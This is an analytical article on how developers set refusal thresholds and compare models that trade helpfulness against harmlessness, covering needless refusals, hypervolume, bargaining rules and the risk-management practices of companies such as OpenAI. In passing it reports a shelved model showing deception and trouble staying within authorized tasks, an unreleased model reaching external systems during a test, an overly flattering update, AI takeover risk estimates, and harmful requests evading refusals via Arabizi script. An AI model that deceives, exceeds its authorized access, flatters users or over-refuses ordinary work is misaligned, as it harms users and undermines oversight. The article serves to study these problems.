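Suppose the developer makes a filter slightly stricter, so that B rises by dB and H by dH. The change adds (1 − p) × n × dB in needless refusals and saves p × m × dH in missed harmful prompts. At the best setting the two are equal, so

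dH/dB = (1 − p) × n / (p × m)

The left side is the slope of the curve that the filter traces as its threshold varies. A good filter catches the obviously harmful prompts first, so the curve starts steep and flattens. The developer should keep tightening the filter as long as the slope is above the value on the right.

The same reasoning applies to a single prompt. If refusing a harmless prompt causes a loss of n and answering a harmful one causes a loss of m, refusing is better when the chance that the prompt is harmful exceeds n/(n + m). If answering a harmful prompt is 100 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the model should refuse any prompt with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. This rule works only if the filter's probabilities are accurate for the prompts that users actually send.

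Instead of a safety floor, a company can set a refusal budget, which is a cap on refusals, and choose the configuration with the highest H within it. Live traffic isn't labeled as harmless or harmful, but when few prompts are harmful, the overall refusal rate is a good guide to B. With B at 13.7%, H at 89.5% and 1% of prompts harmful, a model refuses 14.5% of all prompts, and harmful prompts account for 0.9 points of that. The budget also implies an exchange rate between refusals and misses, since a stricter cap means accepting more misses.

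### A floor applied to five Arabic-capable models

Zbib and colleagues applied a safety floor to real models in their study of Arabic refusals. They carried out 130 training runs on five models and tested the results on 12,077 human-written prompts. They required an H of at least 90%, then chose the configuration with the lowest B. They describe the 90% floor as illustrative, not as a universal safety standard.

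| Model | Before training: B, H | Selected with a floor of 90%: B, H | Lowest reported B with a floor of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 19.4%, 86.2% | 16.5%, 92.3% | 39.9% |
| Fanar | 28.8%, 74.7% | 14.0%, 90.0% | none |
| Llama 8B | 10.6%, 79.6% | 22.0%, 92.8% | 31.2% |
| Qwen 3B | 9.5%, 71.1% | 22.6%, 92.8% | 30.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 8.3%, 69.9% | 18.6%, 92.4% | 27.3% |

None of the original models met the floor. Training improved both rates for ALLaM and Fanar. The other three models met the floor only by refusing at least about twice as many harmless prompts as before.

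Tightening the floor to 95% raises B by a further 7.8 to 23.4 points among the models that can meet it. ALLaM's increase is so large partly because many of its tested configurations fall just below the floor and none falls just above it. The closest one below refuses 94.8% of harmful prompts and 24.3% of harmless ones, while the next one up refuses 98.2% and 39.9%. A company that insisted on 95% would accept almost 16 more needless refusals per hundred harmless prompts because the closest configuration misses the floor by 0.2 points. It would do better to train a few more configurations between these two.

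The figures for the 95% floor also leave out models with further preference training or an added filter. Fanar has no qualifying configuration in the table, but a version trained on pairs of better and worse responses refused about 97% of harmful prompts and 30% of harmless ones. Whether a model can meet a floor may therefore depend on how many configurations the developer has tried.

### What the 90% floor implies for Qwen 7B

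Three versions of Qwen 7B illustrate the trade-off in meeting these floors. The original has a B of 8.3% and an H of 69.9%. The version the rule selected has a B of 18.6% and an H of 92.4%. Further training on preference pairs gives a version in between, with a B of 13.7% and an H of 89.5%, half a percentage point below the floor.

If 1% of prompts are harmful, 10,000 prompts include 100 harmful ones. Moving from the original to the middle version adds about 535 needless refusals and prevents 19.6 misses, or about 27 needless refusals for each miss prevented. Moving from the middle to the selected version adds about 485 more needless refusals but prevents only 2.9 more misses, or about 167 for each miss prevented. The middle version is therefore best if a miss is between about 27 and 167 times as bad as a needless refusal. A company with a 90% floor rejects the middle version, and so acts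 as if a miss were at least 167 times as bad.

This range depends heavily on how common harmful prompts are.

| Share of prompts that are harmful | Cost of a miss, in needless refusals, for which the middle version is best |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 275 to 1,690 |
| 1% | 27 to 167 |
| 10.4% (the share in the test set) | 2.4 to 15 |

A company that simply added up penalties over the test prompts would thus treat harmful requests as about ten times as common as in the 1% case and choose a much stricter model than its users need.

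The range also depends on which other versions are available. Zbib and colleagues tested the selected version with an extra filter, Llama Guard 3, which lowered B to 11.6% and H to 86.9%. If the company can also choose this filtered version, it is the best of the four when a miss is as bad as 19 to 80 needless refusals, and the middle version is best only between 80 and 167. The filter lowered H for four of the five models after training, which is odd for a safety filter. Llama Guard 3 doesn't officially support Arabic.

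A miss isn't always harmful, either. In the earlier sample of 44 misses, 25 contained harmful content, and another nine were partial refusals that still revealed something. If only the 25 count as harmful, a miss is on average 57% as bad as a harmful answer, and the range of 27 to 167 needless refusals per miss becomes about 48 to 294 per harmful answer. Forty-four responses from several models are too few for a precise correction, but they show that a company that weights a miss in the formula as heavily as a harmful answer will end up with a model that refuses too much.

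### Errors near the line

When a model scores close to the floor, small errors can change whether it qualifies. Zbib and colleagues repeated the selected training runs with three random seeds, which determine things like the order of the training examples. Four models stayed above 90% every time. Fanar did so in two of three runs, with a mean H of 89.95% and a standard deviation of 0.41 points. If Fanar fails, the next qualifying configuration has a B of 19.5% instead of 14.0%. A difference in H too small for any user to notice would then determine whether the model refuses another 5.5% of harmless prompts.

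The automatic judge is a bigger problem. A separate model, Qwen3Guard, labeled each response as a refusal or not. To check its labels, two people independently labeled 300 responses without seeing them. The two agreed on 89.0% of the responses and then settled their disagreements. Qwen3Guard matched the final human labels 88.7% of the time (95% interval 85.3% to 91.7%). A second automatic judge, Aya Expanse 32B, matched 91.0%, but the difference is too small to show that it was better.

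On a balanced part of the audit, the judge's errors made the models look better on both rates. The automatic labels gave a B of 16.7% and an H of 82.0%, while the human labels gave 23.3% and 76.7%. If the judge overstated H by the same 5.3 points on the full test, all five selected models would fall below the floor, since the best of them scored 92.8%. This correction is rough because the audit sample was small and had a different mix of prompts. Still, a company that wants a true H of 90% should probably aim several points higher on the automatic score, or correct the score against human labels first.

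A model can also meet the floor in one form of a language and miss it in another. Many Arabic speakers type in Arabizi, which uses Latin letters and numerals. On a separate set of Arabizi prompts, the selected version of Qwen 3B refused 34.8% of harmful ones. The best model, Llama, refused 88.6%, but also 57.1% of harmless ones. None of the five met the floor. The judge was also less accurate on Arabizi, at 77.5%. Someone who wants a harmful answer can switch scripts, so how well a model refuses them depends more on its weakest script than on its average.

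### How developers set release standards

Developers' release standards look more like floors than weighted sums, although they often have no numerical threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its 2025 policy on severe risks, the company doesn't deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized." For models that reach the "Critical" level, the same standard also applies during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release them. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

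The required safeguards thus rise with the model's abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards for its release. A fixed floor on refusals would not account for this change, because failing to refuse a hacking request does more damage when the model is better at hacking.

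Later that month, OpenAI held back a model, as a safety floor requires when no candidate meets it. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

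OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes how the company now moves a model from research to use by employees and then to public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Before employees use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests and examines alerts from internal use. OpenAI acknowledges that demanding stronger evidence slows releases, but says it gives the company more confidence to go ahead.

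OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and expects that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in other industries.

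A release standard protects only against the failures that someone tests for. In 2025, for example, a ChatGPT update passed OpenAI's checks, but the company had to withdraw it because it was too flattering.

### The view that developers buy safety

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* offers a competing account, in which a developer is willing to give up only so much usefulness and chooses the measures that reduce risk most per unit of usefulness lost. There are then two ways to make AI safer. Researchers can invent measures that give more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or somebody can persuade the developer to give up more.

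A safety budget sets a floor on helpfulness instead of harmlessness. A company that requires helpfulness of at least 0.65 picks the most harmless configuration that qualifies, which is c. A company that requires harmlessness of at least 0.70 and picks the most helpful configuration also chooses c. But their choices differ if a new technique adds 0.15 to the harmlessness of b and c, moving them to (0.85, 0.70) and (0.68, 0.90). The company with the safety budget stays with c, and its harmlessness rises from 0.75 to 0.90. The company with the safety floor switches to b, and its harmlessness falls from 0.75 to 0.70. It has used the whole improvement, and a little more, to make its product more helpful. Anyone who relies on a floor for safety therefore has to raise it as techniques improve.

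OpenAI's behavior fits either account. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes balancing capability development with risk mitigation, and the Preparedness Framework as "guiding hard tradeoffs." Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra looks like enforcing a floor, but a company weighing safety against delay might have done the same, because the delay was short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, only weeks after the earlier model's planned date. A better test would be a case in which meeting the standard delayed a company's release by a year or lost it a large share of its customers.

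Redwood Research doesn't claim that the budget account always holds. The account fits a developer who cares about the risks but is in a hurry, or one who will make concessions to safety-minded staff up to a fixed limit. It fits badly when the pressure comes from regulators, the public or poorly informed employees, because the developer then adopts whatever measures satisfy them, and those may not be the ones that reduce risk most. This weakens the argument that a floor is good because outsiders can check it, since companies under a checkable rule may put their effort into whatever the rule measures. For example, a refusal rate is easy to check, but it doesn't show how bad the model's remaining answers are.

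A law could instead cap the risk directly, for example by forbidding a company to impose more than a certain chance per year of AI taking control from people. A Redwood Research author agrees that such a cap would lead to efficient choices but thinks it is implausible. The author expects companies to impose a takeover risk of 10% or 20% a year, and thinks a government that believed the risk was that high would take far more drastic action than debating whether to allow 10% or 20%. If companies do have to show that their risk is below some threshold, the author expects the threshold to be reasonable but the risk assessments to be wrong.

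### Where the floor comes from

Some floors come from law. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework that explains how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, and says some of its internal practices go further than the law requires. Companies set other floors themselves and can change them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did this because an unreleased model had gained access to external systems during a test. Revising a standard after an incident is sensible, but a company that can rewrite its floor at any time can also lower it when a competitor gets ahead. OpenAI says it will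 push for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

For ordinary harms, a company can derive the floor from how it weighs misses against needless refusals, as Zbib and colleagues recommend. Suppose a company considers a miss as bad as 50 needless refusals and expects 1% of its prompts to be harmful. Of the four versions of Qwen 7B, the best for this company is the one with the extra filter, which has an H of 86.9%. A floor of 90%, chosen only because it is a round number, would rule that version out. If harmful prompts rose to 10% of traffic, the same weighting would make a stricter version than any of those four the better choice, such as a checkpoint with a B of 26.1% and an H of 95.3%. A floor set this way therefore needs updating when the share of harmful prompts changes.

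Once the company writes the calculated result down as a floor, a manager under pressure to ship can't quietly redo the calculation with more favorable numbers. The company has to set the floor before it sees the frontier, because anyone who sets it afterwards can place it just below whichever model they already wanted to release.

Nobody can estimate how much damage the rarest and worst harms would do well enough to derive a floor this way, so a government or a company's leadership has to decide how much risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, the leaders who decide whether a model is safe enough to release also run the company that profits from releasing it.

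## Do the answers depend on units, ranges and the other methods compared?

With most of the rules described so far, which model or method comes out best can depend on whether a developer writes a refusal rate as 0.15 or 15%, adds a constant to every harmlessness score, or includes one more weak method in the comparison. These choices shouldn't affect the result, because they don't change how any model responds to its users.

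### Two methods and a movable corner

Suppose models are scored on helpfulness and harmlessness, in that order. Method A produces one model, at (0.7, 0.7), and method B produces two, at (1.0, 0.3) and (0.3, 1.0). Neither method dominates the other, and their hypervolumes depend on how the researcher sets up the plot.

| Set-up | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner at (0, 0) | 0.49 | 0.51 | B |
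| Corner at (0.2, 0.2) | 0.25 | 0.15 | A |
| All scores squared, corner at (0, 0) | 0.24 | 0.17 | A |
| Corner 10% of the range below the worst score | 0.22 | 0.10 | A |
| The same rule, with a useless third method at (0, 0) | 0.64 | 0.72 | B |

Moving the corner from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.2) lowers B's score more than A's because B's rectangles are long and thin. Their short sides shrink from 0.3 to 0.1, while the sides of A's square shrink only from 0.7 to 0.5. With the corner at (t, t), B's lead is 0.02 − 0.6t, so the methods tie at about t = 0.033, and B's lead keeps growing as t falls below zero.

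Squaring keeps the scores in the same order and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. But it lowers 0.3 to 0.09 and 0.7 only to 0.49, which again makes B's thin rectangles much thinner.

The last two rows use a common rule that places the corner below the worst score by a tenth of the range. With only A and B, the worst score on each axis is 0.3 and the range is 0.7, so the corner is at 0.23 on both axes. Adding a third method at (0, 0) lowers the worst score to 0 and widens the range to 1, which moves the corner to −0.1. A and B both dominate the third method, but including it makes B the winner.

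Reversals like these are possible whenever two frontiers cross, because a suitable stretch of the scales can give either one the larger hypervolume. Here, only A covers the square between 0.3 and 0.7 on both axes. If a researcher stretches that part of both scales tenfold, A's area grows to 18.5 and B's to 2.7. If the researcher shrinks it to almost nothing, B's area is larger, at about 0.27 to A's 0.09. Both changes keep all the scores in the same order.

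Changing an objective's units does not change the ranking by hypervolume, as long as the corner from which hypervolume is measured is rescaled along with the scores. Watanabe (2023), in *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs*, points out that rescaling each objective to run from 0 to 1 multiplies every hypervolume by the same constant.

### Corners in published comparisons

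Researchers often put the corner at the worst scores they observed. *Large-scale benchmarking of multi-objective soft-computing metaheuristics for redundancy allocation* (2025) compares algorithms for deciding how many spare components a system needs. It uses the worst values among all the algorithms' final solutions and acknowledges that this choice directly affects the assessment. *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) does the same for language models, using the worst scores across all its experiments. For A and B, this rule puts the corner at (0.3, 0.3), so A scores 0.16 and B scores zero, although B has the best model on each objective.

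Percentage leads are even less stable than rankings. A's lead over B rises from about 67% to 115% when the corner moves from 0.2 to 0.23. Percentages from different papers therefore can't be compared, and this applies to the result Tan and colleagues report, that their method's hypervolume on one dataset was about 31.7% higher than that of Rewards-in-Context.

*FairRF* (2026), a search method for fairer classifiers, places the corner a fixed 0.5 beyond the worst values, so the ranking can depend on whether scores are written as fractions or percentages. With the scores of A and B as fractions, the corner would be at −0.2 and B would lead by 0.95 to 0.81. As percentages, the scores would be 30, 70 and 100, the corner would be at 29.5, and A would lead by 1,640 to 70.

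Using a share of the range avoids that problem but requires choosing a range. Dushatskiy, Chebykin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Objective Population Based Training*, take the range from the fronts of every algorithm, in every run and at every stage of evaluation, and place the corner 10% beyond it. The corner is then worse than every point on those fronts, but one poor early result can move it. Lee and colleagues' corner, described earlier, has the same weakness.

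A narrower version of the rule takes the range only from points that no method dominates, so the useless method at (0, 0) has no effect. But a model that refuses everything, at (0, 1.01), and one that refuses nothing, at (1.01, 0), still affect the range because no method dominates either. Adding both moves the corner to about −0.1, and B leads again by 0.72 to 0.64.

This version can also give weak methods a score of zero. Tang, Liang and Li (2026), in *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems*, had this problem with large routing and packing problems, where sometimes only the best algorithm had a hypervolume above zero. They instead based the corner on randomly generated solutions, again with a 10% margin, so the competing algorithms couldn't move it. The closest equivalent for language models is probably the untrained base model,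 which *APEX* uses.

A corner based on random solutions may be very far from the good ones, though, and Watanabe argues for a tight corner. In his example, lower scores are better and the corner is at 1.1 on both objectives. The first objective varies between 0 and 1, but the second never rises above 0.00001. Finding a solution in the best 1% on the second objective hardly changes the hypervolume, but finding one in the best 1% on the first can multiply it by 10.9. An algorithm could therefore get a high hypervolume by working on the first objective alone.

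Something similar can happen with refusal rates. Suppose the harmful-prompt refusal rate H varies from 0.90 to 0.98 across a set of models, and 1 − B, the share of harmless prompts they answer, varies from 0.60 to 0.92. With the corner at (0, 0), going from the worst H to the best raises a model's area by 9%, while going from the worst B to the best raises it by 53%. A tight corner would correct this imbalance but make the result depend on which models are compared.

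Friedrich and colleagues call the corner arbitrary and say it makes volumes hard to compare. They prefer δ, the factor by which a set of points falls short of the true frontier, because it means the same thing for different problems and for sets of different sizes. Calculating δ doesn't require a corner, but the scores must have a true zero. For example, a score of 0.7 falls short of 1.0 by a factor of 1.43, but adding 10 to every score reduces that factor to 1.03.

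### Why reward-model scores have no natural unit or zero

Most reward models learn from pairs of responses. Annotators choose the better response in each pair, and training adjusts the scores r₁ and r₂ to fit

P(first response preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

This formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding 5 to every score changes none of the predictions, so a score of zero has no particular meaning, and (0, 0) is an arbitrary reference point for measuring hypervolume on such scores. The cost model in Safe RLHF is an exception, because its training includes safety labels that make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe.

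A score gap of 1 means annotators would prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. The gap therefore measures how reliably people agree, rather than how much better one response is. If careless annotators label the harmlessness data, they agree less often, so training produces smaller gaps. Harmlessness then seems to vary less than it would with careful annotators, even though the responses are the same.

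Many comparisons also mix different kinds of score. Lee and colleagues score helpfulness and harmlessness with reward models of this type. For humor, they use the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a response is humorous. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.73 adds about 1 to the logit, and so does raising it from 0.99 to 0.996. Another researcher could reasonably plot p itself, which would keep the responses in the same order but change the shape of the frontier and perhaps its knee.

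Results from Tan and colleagues show how much the scale can matter. They scored the same methods with reward models and with a large language model judge that gave marks from 0 to 10. One of their models, trained on a single reward, averaged 1.91 for helpfulness and −1.23 for harmlessness on the reward models. A model trained with GAPO, a method that tries to improve several rewards at once, averaged 1.72 and −0.33. Switching to the GAPO model loses 0.21 units of helpfulness for each unit of harmlessness gained. On the judge's scale, the first model averaged 5.79 and 8.47 and the second 5.18 and 8.87, so the same switch loses about 1.5. Someone who values the two units equally would switch under the reward models' scores but not under the judge's. A weight of 50% therefore has no fixed meaning, even though part of the difference may come from the judge and the reward models disagreeing about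 the responses.

Where zero falls on the scale matters in this example too. Of the six larger models that Tan and colleagues tested, only one had a positive average score on both reward models. With the corner at (0, 0), the other five would have no hypervolume, although all six would have some on the judge's scale.

Weighted sums are very sensitive to units. With equal weights, c is the best of configurations a to e. Still with equal weights, multiplying all the helpfulness scores by ten makes a the best, and dividing them by ten makes e the best. Expected utility has the same problem when the weights are evenly spread. Multiplying helpfulness by ten raises a's share of users from 22% to 74%, even though users' preferences haven't changed. Adding a constant to an objective makes no difference, because every configuration's total changes by the same amount.

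Lee and colleagues describe this problem in MO-ODPO, a training method that marks as preferred whichever of two responses has the higher weighted score. If one reward varies much more than the other, it determines nearly every comparison. MO-ODPO therefore rescales each reward by its range, which the developer has to know in advance.

MAESTRO, Lee and colleagues' own method, avoids this requirement in one part of its training, the search for preferences that the model serves worst, which it then trains on more. For this search, it replaces each reward with its approximate rank among the responses in the current batch. Exact ranks depend only on the order of the rewards, so stretching the scale doesn't change them. Range-based rescaling produced much the same frontiers, so the main benefit of ranks is that nobody has to know the ranges. The model itself still trains on the raw rewards.

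Using ranks instead of scores would not fix the problem with hypervolume, because ranks depend on which other methods are compared. If we rank the scores of A and B on each axis, A is at (2, 2) and B is at (3, 1) and (1, 3), so B has the larger hypervolume, 5 to 4. Adding a method with scores of (0.5, 0.5), which A dominates, moves A to (3, 3) and B to (4, 1) and (1, 4). A then has the larger hypervolume, 9 to 7.

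### The users built into hypervolume

Researchers often choose hypervolume because they don't want to assume anything about users' preferences. But Zhang and Golovin (2020), in *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization*, proved that hypervolume is itself an average of users' utilities, for one particular kind of user:

HV(S) = c_k × E_λ[ max over p in S of s_λ(p − r) ]

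s_λ(y) = min over i of ( max(0, y_i / λ_i) )^k

Here S is the set of operating points, r is the corner and k is the number of objectives. The vector λ describes a user and is drawn uniformly from the unit vectors with no negative entries. The constant c_k depends only on k and equals π/4 when k = 2.

This has the same form as the expected utility metric. A user with λ = (0.8, 0.6) wants four units of helpfulness above the corner for every three units of harmlessness, and gains no utility from a surplus of either. With the corner at (0, 0), this user gets a utility of 0.77 from A and 0.25 from B. A user with λ = (0.96, 0.28) cares far more about helpfulness, and gets 0.53 from A and 1.09 from B.

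Each user corresponds to a direction from the corner of the plot, and their utility is the squared distance in that direction to the edge of the area that the method dominates. A user with twice the distance therefore counts four times as much, or eight times as much with three objectives, where the distance is cubed.

Moving the corner, even just to make a plot tidier, replaces these users with a different population, because they measure their proportions from the corner. About 52% of users prefer B to A when the corner is at (0, 0), but only about 25% do when it is at (0.2, 0.2).

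The same hypervolume can represent two different kinds of user. On the earlier reading, it is the share of users whose minimum requirements a method can meet. Those users care only about passing two thresholds, while Zhang and Golovin's want fixed proportions and always benefit from more of both. Few researchers would defend either as a realistic description of a chatbot's users.

The formula is still useful for computation because a program can draw random values of λ, find the best point for each, and average the results instead of working out overlapping volumes. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest this random estimate for training many models at once. They describe their constant z as tunable, so it gives the developer the same freedom as moving the corner.

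### A comparison of five methods

Lee and colleagues' full results show how this affects a real comparison. They used five methods to train LLaMA-2-7B, an open model, on three tasks, with five random seeds. Two tasks used BeaverTails, a set of questions to an assistant, and the third was summarizing Reddit posts. The weighted score in the table is the inner product described earlier.

| Method | Harmless and helpful: hypervolume, weighted score | Humorous and helpful: hypervolume, weighted score | Summary quality and faithfulness: hypervolume, weighted score |
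|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.790, 0.976 | 5.540, 0.995 | 0.923, 0.329 |
| Bone Soups | 9.475, 1.124 | 6.976, 1.232 | 1.470, 0.645 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.603, 0.828 | 4.547, 0.901 | 1.321, 0.331 |
| Panacea | 7.717, 0.766 | 4.464, 0.766 | 0.790, 0.670 |
| MAESTRO | 10.590, 1.320 | 8.867, 1.505 | 1.478, 0.604 |

MAESTRO ranks first on both assistant tasks by either score, and its leads are several times the variation between seeds. It also stayed ahead when the researchers re-scored the responses with other reward models. Because it leads on both scores, changing the corner or the units would probably not overturn the result.

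On summarization, Panacea ranks last by hypervolume and first by the weighted score. It scored badly on the weighting that suited it least, but about 2.52 on the one that suited it best, compared with about 2.07 for the next-best method. That suggests it does very well on one of the two objectives and badly on the other. It would probably lose first place if the scale of the objective it does well on were shrunk.

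MAESTRO's hypervolume lead over Bone Soups on this task is too small to count, and it also depends on the corner from which hypervolume is measured. If Panacea's poor results set that corner, leaving Panacea out of the comparison could give Bone Soups the higher hypervolume.

The weighted score and hypervolume are sensitive to different choices. Multiplying one reward by ten can change the ranking by weighted score. Adding a constant to one reward can't, because it raises every method's score by the same amount, and adding a sixth method doesn't change the other five scores. Multiplying one reward by ten doesn't change the hypervolume ranking if the corner is rescaled too, but adding a sixth method can change that ranking by moving the corner. A lead in both scores is therefore better evidence than a lead in one.

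Lee and colleagues also explain why the summarization results are so close. They checked how often the two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order, which would happen half the time if the objectives were unrelated. On BeaverTails, the harmlessness and helpfulness models ranked only 26.1% of pairs in the same order, so those objectives conflict. The figure for the two summarization models was 43.6%, which leaves little trade-off on which methods could differ. This check uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't depend on units or a corner.

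### The knee and the range of the sweep

The distance rule rescales each objective by its range, so multiplying helpfulness by ten or adding a constant can't move the knee. But the range depends on the most extreme models the developer trained. Suppose the developer trains models a to d but not e, the most cautious one. Helpfulness then runs from 0.45 to 0.95 and harmlessness from 0.20 to 0.88.

| Configuration | Distance with e (x + y − 1) | Distance without e |
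|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| c | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| d | 0.28 | 0 |
| e | 0 | |

Removing e moves the knee from c to b, even though both models are still available with the same scores. The exchange rate built into the rule falls from 1.07 to 0.50/0.68, or 0.74. Moving from b to c gives up 0.85 units of helpfulness per unit of harmlessness, which is worthwhile at a rate of 1.07 but not at 0.74. A developer who wanted to ship b could get the rule to select it by ending the sweep early.

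A nonlinear change of scale can have the same effect. Squaring the helpfulness scores and leaving the harmlessness scores unchanged puts b 0.26 beyond the line and c 0.23 beyond it.

### Bargaining rules

Before proposing a formula, we can list the changes that shouldn't affect the answer, then look for a rule whose answer stays the same under all of them. John Nash did this in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He considered two people who can agree on any of a set of outcomes. If they fail to agree, each gets a fixed fallback, and the two fallbacks together are called the disagreement point. For a trade-off frontier, helpfulness and harmlessness take the place of the two people.

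Nash set out four axioms:

- No other available outcome is better for one person without being worse for the other.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, both people gain equally.
- Changing the unit or the zero of either person's utility doesn't change the agreement.
- Removing outcomes that the two people didn't choose doesn't change the agreement.

He proved that only one rule satisfies all four, if the two people can also agree to lotteries between outcomes. They should pick the outcome with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point:

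(helpfulness − d₁) × (harmlessness − d₂)

It is easy to see why units drop out. Multiplying helpfulness by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same configuration wins.

This product is also the hypervolume of a single point, with the disagreement point as the corner. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the products for a to e are 0.19, 0.47, 0.51, 0.40 and 0.14, so the rule selects c, and it still selects c if e is dropped. A hypervolume rule with a fixed corner is therefore better justified for choosing one model than for scoring a whole family, where Nash's proof doesn't apply.

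The disagreement point matters as much as the corner did. Suppose users can already get a model with a helpfulness of 0.5 elsewhere, so the disagreement point is (0.5, 0). The products are then 0.09 for a, 0.19 for b and 0.14 for c, while d and e are worse than the fallback. The rule now selects b. The developer can at least base the choice of fallback on facts, such as which model the company would keep running if it released nothing new. That model's scores are also a better reference than zero on a reward model's arbitrary scale.

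Heidari and colleagues define the knee as the point with the largest rectangle measured from the nadir point. The rectangle's area is the same product with a different fallback. The nadir point combines the worst scores on the frontier, so it depends on which points the sweep includes. Point c has the largest rectangle when e is included (0.29, against 0.25 for b), but removing e puts b narrowly ahead, at 0.14 to 0.13.

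Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to Nash's last axiom in 1975. They argued that if new options improve what one side can get, that side shouldn't end up worse off. Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose a new technique raises b's harmlessness from 0.55 to 0.65 and changes nothing else. The product for b rises to 0.55, so the rule switches from c to b, and the harmlessness of the chosen model falls from 0.75 to 0.65.

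Their alternative gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. On a short list of models, we can pick the one whose smaller fraction is largest. From a fallback of (0, 0), the most either side can gain is 0.95. Configuration c gets 72% of that for helpfulness and 79% for harmlessness. The improved b gets only 68% for harmlessness, so the rule still selects c. With a short list the protection is only partial, since raising b's harmlessness score to 0.69 would lift its smaller fraction above c's 72% and make this rule switch too.

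However, the rule depends on the best score on each objective, and therefore on which models the sweep includes. If the developer never trains d or e, the most harmless model is c, at 0.75. The smaller fraction is then 73% for b and 72% for c, so the choice changes to b, whereas Nash's rule would still select c.

Both rules can select a different point when scores are rescaled nonlinearly. For example, squaring only the helpfulness scores makes Nash's rule select b, by 0.40 to 0.35. Both rules also treat the objectives as parties with equal claims, which is hard to justify here. Harmlessness may reflect the interests of thousands of people who never use the chatbot, while helpfulness may reflect those of a hobbyist who wants a quicker answer. A developer can give harmlessness more influence by raising its score to a power in Nash's product. Squaring it still selects c, and cubing it selects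 d. But someone must then choose the power, which is as hard as choosing a weight.

Tan and colleagues borrow the idea of negotiation but not these axioms. Their training method treats each objective as a player and allows a temporary loss on one if the sum of the others' estimated gains is large enough. An objective with larger numbers therefore has more influence unless it is rescaled first.

### Rules that need only the order of the scores

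A safety floor works even if the steps on the harmlessness scale are uneven. Squaring all the harmlessness scores turns a floor of 0.70 into 0.49, and the same three configurations pass. The rule then picks the most helpful of the three, which also requires only their order. Dropping e doesn't change the result either. Dominance is just as robust, because it depends only on which of two scores is higher.

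This robustness limits what such rules can do. From order alone, we know only that b is more helpful and c is more harmless. To choose between them, a developer has to always put one objective first, measure the size of the gaps, or set a threshold. A floor sets that threshold in advance, on one objective. Dominance doesn't set one, so it can't be used to choose between A and B.

In the table below, the developer converts any fixed corner, floor, aspiration or fallback along with the scores, but leaves the weights unchanged. The last column covers methods or configurations that wouldn't themselves win.

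| Rule | New unit for one objective | New zero for one objective | Curved change, such as squaring | Adding or dropping other options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Safety floor | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Nash's product, fixed fallback | Survives | Survives | Can change | Survives |
| Hypervolume, fixed corner | Survives | Survives | Can change | Survives |
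| Hypervolume, corner set by the worst scores | Survives | Survives | Can change | Can change |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule | Survives | Survives | Can change | Can change |
| Knee by the distance rule | Survives | Survives | Can change | Can change |
| Weighted sum or expected utility | Can change | Survives | Can change | Survives |
| Aspiration point | Can change | Survives | Can change | Survives |

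## How random measurement error flatters a frontier

A model's measured score is an average over a limited set of test prompts, so it differs a little from the average over all the prompts its users might send. Even if these errors are random and average out to zero, the scores of the models a developer selects will tend to be too high, because picking the highest scores favors models whose errors happened to be positive.

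Suppose 20 configurations all have a true refusal rate of 0.70 on harmful prompts. Testing each on about 525 prompts gives a standard error of 0.02, so about two thirds of the measured rates fall within 0.02 of the truth. The best of the 20 measured rates averages about 0.737. If a developer picks that configuration and tests it again on new prompts, its expected rate is back to 0.70, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

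The inflation here is 1.87 standard errors. It would be 1.16 with five configurations and 2.51 with 100, so it grows slowly as a developer tries more configurations. Using four times as many prompts halves the standard error, and therefore halves the inflation.

The real effect differs from this calculation for two reasons. First, developers usually test every configuration on the same prompts, and a batch of unusually easy prompts raises all the scores together without changing which is highest. If half of the error variance is shared, the winner's average advantage from luck falls from 0.037 to 0.026. Second, configurations differ in quality, so the winner is usually better than average as well as lucky. If the true rates vary as much as the errors do, about half of the winner's measured lead is real.

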